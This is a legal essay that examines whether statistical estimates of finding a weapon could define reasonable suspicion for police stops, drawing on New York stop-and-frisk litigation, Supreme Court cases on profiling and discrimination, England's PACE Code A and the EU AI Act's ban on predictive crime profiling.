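### Why courts will not name a percentage

The Supreme Court has said that reasonable suspicion can fall "considerably short" of more likely than not. The minimum is therefore well below 50%, but it could be 30% or 3%, because the Court has repeatedly declined to give a number. It tells judges to weigh all the circumstances together and to respect an officer's experience. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), it relied on common sense about how people behave, noting that empirical studies of suspicious behaviour were unavailable. Goel and colleagues reply that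 stop records are beginning to provide this evidence.

A percentage would also leave out individualised suspicion, the legal requirement that an officer have grounds for suspecting the particular person he stops. If one in ten people leaving a bar had an illegal knife, an officer who stopped one of them at random would have a 10% chance of finding a knife, far better than in most of New York's weapon stops. But the stop would be unlawful, because his grounds for suspecting that person would apply equally to all the other customers.

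Courts let officers rely on signs that many innocent people share. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the stop of an air traveller who matched a government profile of drug couriers. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that officers had used such profiles to treat almost anything as suspicious, including getting off the plane first, getting off last, acting nervous and acting too calm. Fitting a score to past stops would at least show whether any of these signs had predicted that officers would find drugs.

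Courts pay more attention to hit rates at checkpoints, where officers stop cars without suspecting anyone in particular. The Supreme Court upheld an immigration checkpoint where officers found people they could deport in 171 of 146,000 vehicles, or about 0.1%, and a drink-driving checkpoint with a hit rate of 1.6%. Yet in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) it ruled against a drug checkpoint with a higher hit rate than either, where 9% of stops led to an arrest. The Court distinguished the checkpoints by their purpose, because police may run them for road safety or immigration control but not to look for ordinary crime.

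Justice Antonin Scalia came close to naming a figure for stops based on suspicion in a 2014 dissent. He suggested that a single traffic violation could justify suspicion of drunk driving only if at least one in 20 drivers who commit such violations were drunk. However, lower courts don't have to follow a dissent.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr, writing about search warrants, worries that numbers would make judges less careful. The police choose what to tell the judge, and a judge who reads that a search has a 40% chance of success may not think to ask what the police left out. Goel and colleagues answer that judges who review stops may not often ask this anyway.

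### Four plaintiffs in the Floyd case

Goel and colleagues calculated the chance of finding a weapon in the stops of four of the men who sued in the Floyd case. Scheindlin had heard evidence about the same stops and held all four unlawful.

| Plaintiff | Main reasons on the form | Estimated chance | What the judge concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Almonor | Fits description, furtive movements | 3% | "Young black male" was too general a description |
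| Cornelio McDonald | Suspicious bulge, investigation | 4% | The officer did not see a suspicious bulge, and the crime patterns he cited were too general |
| Nicholas Peart | Fits description, suspicious bulge, witness report | 1% | An anonymous call was not enough, and the officers saw no suspicious bulge |
| David Ourlicht | Suspicious bulge | 4% | Walking oddly was not enough, and any bulge was a notebook |

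Goel and colleagues reason that if a 3% chance of finding a weapon was too low to justify stopping Almonor, who was 13, there is a straightforward argument that stops with a lower chance were also unjustified. Those would include about 80% of the NYPD's weapon stops in 2011 and 2012.

This inference assumes that the stop was unlawful because the chance of a weapon was too low, but Scheindlin did not use the estimate, and her reasons depended on details that the form leaves out. People had called 911 about some forty youths fighting and throwing garbage cans, and the only description the officers had was that the youths were young Black men. If a caller had instead given her name and described one boy's face, clothes and gun, and Almonor had matched the description exactly, the stop might well have been lawful. Yet the officer could have ticked the same boxes, and the model would then still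 have given 3%.

The estimates also don't match how strong Judge Scheindlin thought each case was. She called Peart's stop a close call, although it had the lowest estimate of the four. A caller had described three men, their clothes and their location, and said that one had a gun. Peart and his two companions fit the description. Scheindlin ruled for Peart because the Supreme Court had already held that an anonymous tip of this kind can't justify a stop by itself. She didn't describe McDonald's stop as close, although its estimate was four times as high as Peart's.

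Part of the explanation is that some recorded reasons were wrong. McDonald's 4% estimate depends partly on a suspicious bulge that the judge did not believe the officer had seen. In Almonor's case, the officer left the bulge box blank on the night of the stop, reported a bulge on a computer form the next morning, and later testified that he hadn't seen one. This supports Kerr's worry, because a judge who began with the estimate could easily have missed the false record of a bulge that helped produce it.

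A successful search doesn't make a stop lawful either. Officers found a knife on another plaintiff, Ian Provost, but Scheindlin held his stop unlawful because she didn't believe the officer had seen the knife beforehand.

The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many stops were unlawful. Jeffrey Fagan, the plaintiffs' expert, used a much more cautious method, counting stops as apparently unjustified only if the ticked boxes were plainly inadequate. He found about 200,000 such stops from 2004 to mid-2012, or roughly 6% of the stops that didn't begin with a radio call. Scheindlin thought this number was far too low, because his method accepted forms with only "furtive movements" and "high crime area" ticked, but she wrote that the true number would almost certainly never be known.

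### Should courts judge the whole programme?

Goel and colleagues want courts to treat stops as a programme that a department runs, as they already do with checkpoints. A judge would ask how often the stops succeed, how intrusive they are, and whether the police could achieve the same aim with less harm. The department could have officers follow the score by default but let them depart from it for a good reason. If officers objected that the score left out something important, the department could add it to the form.

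This approach would also let judges count the burden on minorities against a programme. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer's real motive doesn't matter under the Fourth Amendment if the facts justified the stop. Motives are hard to prove, but one can measure how a programme affects different groups without knowing what any officer was thinking.

A good average could hide bad stops. Suppose a department makes 200 stops with a 45% chance of success and 800 with a 1% chance. The overall hit rate is almost 10%, which would look acceptable in court, yet four fifths of the people stopped had almost nothing suspicious about them. A review of the programme would therefore have to supplement the requirement of individualised suspicion, which Goel and colleagues want to keep.

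The legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson argues in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015) that courts developed the reasonable suspicion standard for officers who watched a stranger and described what they saw. He worries that an officer who can look up that stranger's record, associates and past movements may find enough to justify a stop even if the person is doing nothing unusual.

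This objection applies more strongly to tools that flag drivers by their travel patterns than to the New York score, which gives points only for things an officer notices at the scene. The area thresholds are closer to Ferguson's concern, because where the threshold is zero, a stop can pass based on the place alone.

### Ethnicity and group statistics after *Vasquez Perdomo*

In 2025 a federal court in California ordered immigration officers in the Los Angeles area to stop detaining people solely because of four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash or bus stop, and type of work. The Supreme Court put the order on hold on 8 September 2025 while the case continued (*Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*).

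The Court's order gave no reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his own vote. He wrote that about 10% of the people in the region were in the country illegally, and that many of them worked in certain jobs and spoke little English. He said ethnicity alone could not justify a stop but could be a "relevant factor" alongside others. He also thought the plaintiffs probably had no right to seek such a broad order, because they hadn't shown that officers were likely to stop them again.

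Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that nearly 47% of the district's population is Hispanic or Latino. Quoting an earlier opinion, she added that aggregate statistics "cannot substitute for the individualized suspicion that the Fourth Amendment requires".

If a percentage were enough by itself, officers could stop anyone in Los Angeles at random under Scalia's figure of one in 20, because Kavanaugh put the share of people in the region illegally at 10%. If officers also considered ethnicity, most of the people they stopped would still be innocent. Even if everyone in the region illegally were Latino, they would be only about 21% of its Latino residents. That is far higher than the chance of finding a weapon in nearly all of New York's weapon stops, but officers who acted on it could detain millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

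Kavanaugh relied on *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), which barred roving patrols near the border from stopping cars only because the occupants looked Mexican. As SCOTUSblog explains, the Court still let officers count Mexican appearance as one factor, partly because the government said 85% of unauthorised migrants were Mexican. This percentage doesn't show what share of people of Mexican ancestry were unauthorised, which an officer looking at a driver would need to know. In 2000 a federal appeals court in California decided that Hispanic appearance was no longer relevant there, because the lawful Hispanic population had grown so much.

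Kavanaugh also appealed to common sense, and Stanford Law School's *Whose Common Sense?* says the Court's reasoning relied heavily on it. The legal writer Emma Buchanan argues that type of work is a weak sign too, since roughly 60% of Latinos in the United States work for hourly pay. In December 2025, in a case about sending the National Guard to Illinois, Kavanaugh wrote that officers must not base immigration stops inside the country on race or ethnicity. It is unclear how this fits with treating ethnicity as a relevant factor.

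*Vasquez Perdomo* doesn't allow the NYPD to add ethnicity to a weapon score. It is a temporary order about immigration stops, and the plaintiffs relied on the Fourth Amendment, not equal protection. But it may encourage government lawyers to argue that statistics about a group can help justify stopping one of its members.

### New York's four levels

New York's state courts are supposed to protect people more than federal law does. Since *People v. De Bour* (1976), they have sorted police encounters into four levels, a system no other state has adopted. Mejia (2026), in *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing*, argues that this system no longer works. She reviewed 146 state appeal decisions from the decade after the Floyd ruling and reduced each one to a formula. In one case, matching a description and being near the scene justified accusatory questions (Level 2), and running away then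 justified a stop (Level 3). In over 75% of the decisions, judges relied on vague signs such as furtive movements, flight or presence in a high-crime area.

Mejia's formulas resemble stop scores, except that nobody fitted them to outcomes. The New York score gives no points for flight, a matching description or being near the scene. But it covers only weapon stops, and a good description may be much better evidence in a robbery.

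The formulas also show how a guideline could be useful even when courts are lenient. If a man runs from an officer's questions, a judge may accept the stop that follows, but running wouldn't change the man's score. The guideline wouldn't prevent the questions, though. Mejia would require suspicion of a specific crime for every encounter that police begin. That would affect far more people, because nearly all the encounters the NYPD reports are at Level 1.

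### Proving discrimination across many stops

To show that a police practice denies equal protection, a challenger must prove both that it affects one group more and that officials intended to discriminate. Intent means that they acted at least partly because of the effect on that group. If commanders send officers to a mostly Black district because of its burglaries, they know that the officers will stop mostly Black people, but this knowledge doesn't amount to intent.

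Courts have been reluctant to infer intent to discriminate from statistics. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia presented a study of the state's murder cases. Defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The Supreme Court ruled against him because he hadn't shown that anyone had discriminated in his own case. Many lower courts have applied the same reasoning to the police.

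*Anderson v. Cornejo* (2004) dealt directly with hit rates, the share of searches that find contraband. Black women whom customs officers had searched at Chicago's O'Hare airport sued the officers' supervisors. Strip searches had found contraband on 27.6% of the Black women searched, compared with 45.7% of Hispanic women and 61.6% of Black men. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that these figures showed an unequal effect but not unequal treatment. They were also national figures from a different year and didn't adjust for other differences between the people searched. Black women and white women seem to have had similar hit rates, which weakened the claim of racial bias.

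Easterbrook added that if about 0.1% of Black women returning from abroad were smuggling, a hit rate of 28% was impressive. That rate suggests that officers weren't choosing at random, but officers can do far better than chance with every group and still search one group on less evidence than the others.

He didn't rule out hit rates as evidence, and other judges have suggested that better statistics might succeed. In a Kansas case about a state trooper, the judge described a study that would record the factors behind each stop and use logistic regression to separate legitimate reasons from race. Goel and colleagues think their model comes close to such a study.

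In the Floyd case, Scheindlin used statistics to establish the unequal effect. After adjusting for crime and other local conditions, Fagan had found that officers stopped Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The odds that a stop would lead to an arrest, summons or other action were also 8% lower for Black people. Goel and colleagues later found a much larger gap in weapon stops.

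The city replied that the people stopped had about the same racial make-up as known crime suspects. Scheindlin rejected this comparison because officers had released nearly 90% of the people they stopped without an arrest or summons, and only 13% of stops were based on a specific suspect's description. She saw no reason why innocent people should resemble crime suspects rather than their neighbours.

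She relied mainly on police officials' statements as evidence of intent. Commanders had told officers to stop "the right people", and a senior chief acknowledged in court that this meant young Black and Hispanic people for whom there was reasonable suspicion. McDonald was the only plaintiff who proved discrimination in his own stop. Officers stopped only him, although White and Asian people were leaving a bowling alley about 25 feet away.

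Goel and colleagues suggest that a low estimate could sometimes help prove such a case. If officers stopped a Black man on very weak evidence in a mostly white neighbourhood where they usually required stronger evidence, a court could ask the government to show that race wasn't the reason.

### Is ignoring a fairer rule evidence of intent?

Goel and colleagues argue that if researchers show a department how to make far fewer stops of Black people and still find most of the weapons, courts should treat the department's failure to change as evidence of discrimination. They say a department that won't take an easy step to spare a minority isn't treating members of that minority with equal concern.

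Most courts today would probably disagree, because the Supreme Court has said that intent means more than knowing the consequences. A few trial judges have been more open to the idea. In 2003 a federal court in New Jersey let a discrimination claim go ahead against an agency that knew its decision could burden a minority community and had done nothing to ease the burden. Scheindlin also held New York liable partly because senior officials had shown "deliberate indifference". They had received warnings since 1999, yet stops rose sevenfold between 2002 and 2011. But she was describing a failure to prevent unlawful stops, which is worse than a failure to adopt a better rule for lawful ones.

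The argument would be strongest if the fairer rule found just as many weapons. In the New York replay, police would have missed some weapons even if they had dropped only the least promising stops. A department could therefore say that it kept those stops to find weapons, and a challenger would have to show that this was an excuse.

### England and Wales

Police in England and Wales follow PACE Code A, a code of practice under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. For most searches, the code requires an officer to genuinely suspect that he will find a particular item, such as a knife. His suspicion must also have an objective basis in facts, information or intelligence relevant to how likely he is to find it.

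A stop score could help with the objective part, since it estimates that likelihood, but it couldn't replace the officer's own suspicion. If a device showed a 12% chance but the officer thought the bulge was a phone, he would have no power to search. Using the score only to cancel searches would avoid this problem.

Code A is stricter about personal characteristics than Kavanaugh's opinion is. Unless police have a description of a suspect, officers may not use race, age, sex or a known previous conviction as a reason for a search, even in combination with other factors. They also may not rely on generalisations about which groups commit more crime. The full New York model uses race, age and sex, so officers could not use it as grounds for a search. The short score is closer to what the code allows, but an officer would still need to point to something about the person as well as the area.

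Under a separate law, a senior officer who expects serious violence can authorise searches without suspicion in a particular area for a limited time.

### The European Union's ban on some crime prediction

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or on personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

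The short New York score would probably fall outside the Act when an officer adds up the three items in his head, because the Act covers machine-based systems. The full model on a handheld computer might count as AI, but the ban still might not apply if the officer had already seen something like a knife handle and used the model only to decide whether to go ahead. If the form contained little more than a vague "furtive movement" and the person's age, race and sex, the police would find it much harder to argue that they had started from objective facts.

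A system that used travel records to flag drivers as probable smugglers would be more likely to break the ban, because it would produce the suspicion before any officer had seen evidence of a crime.
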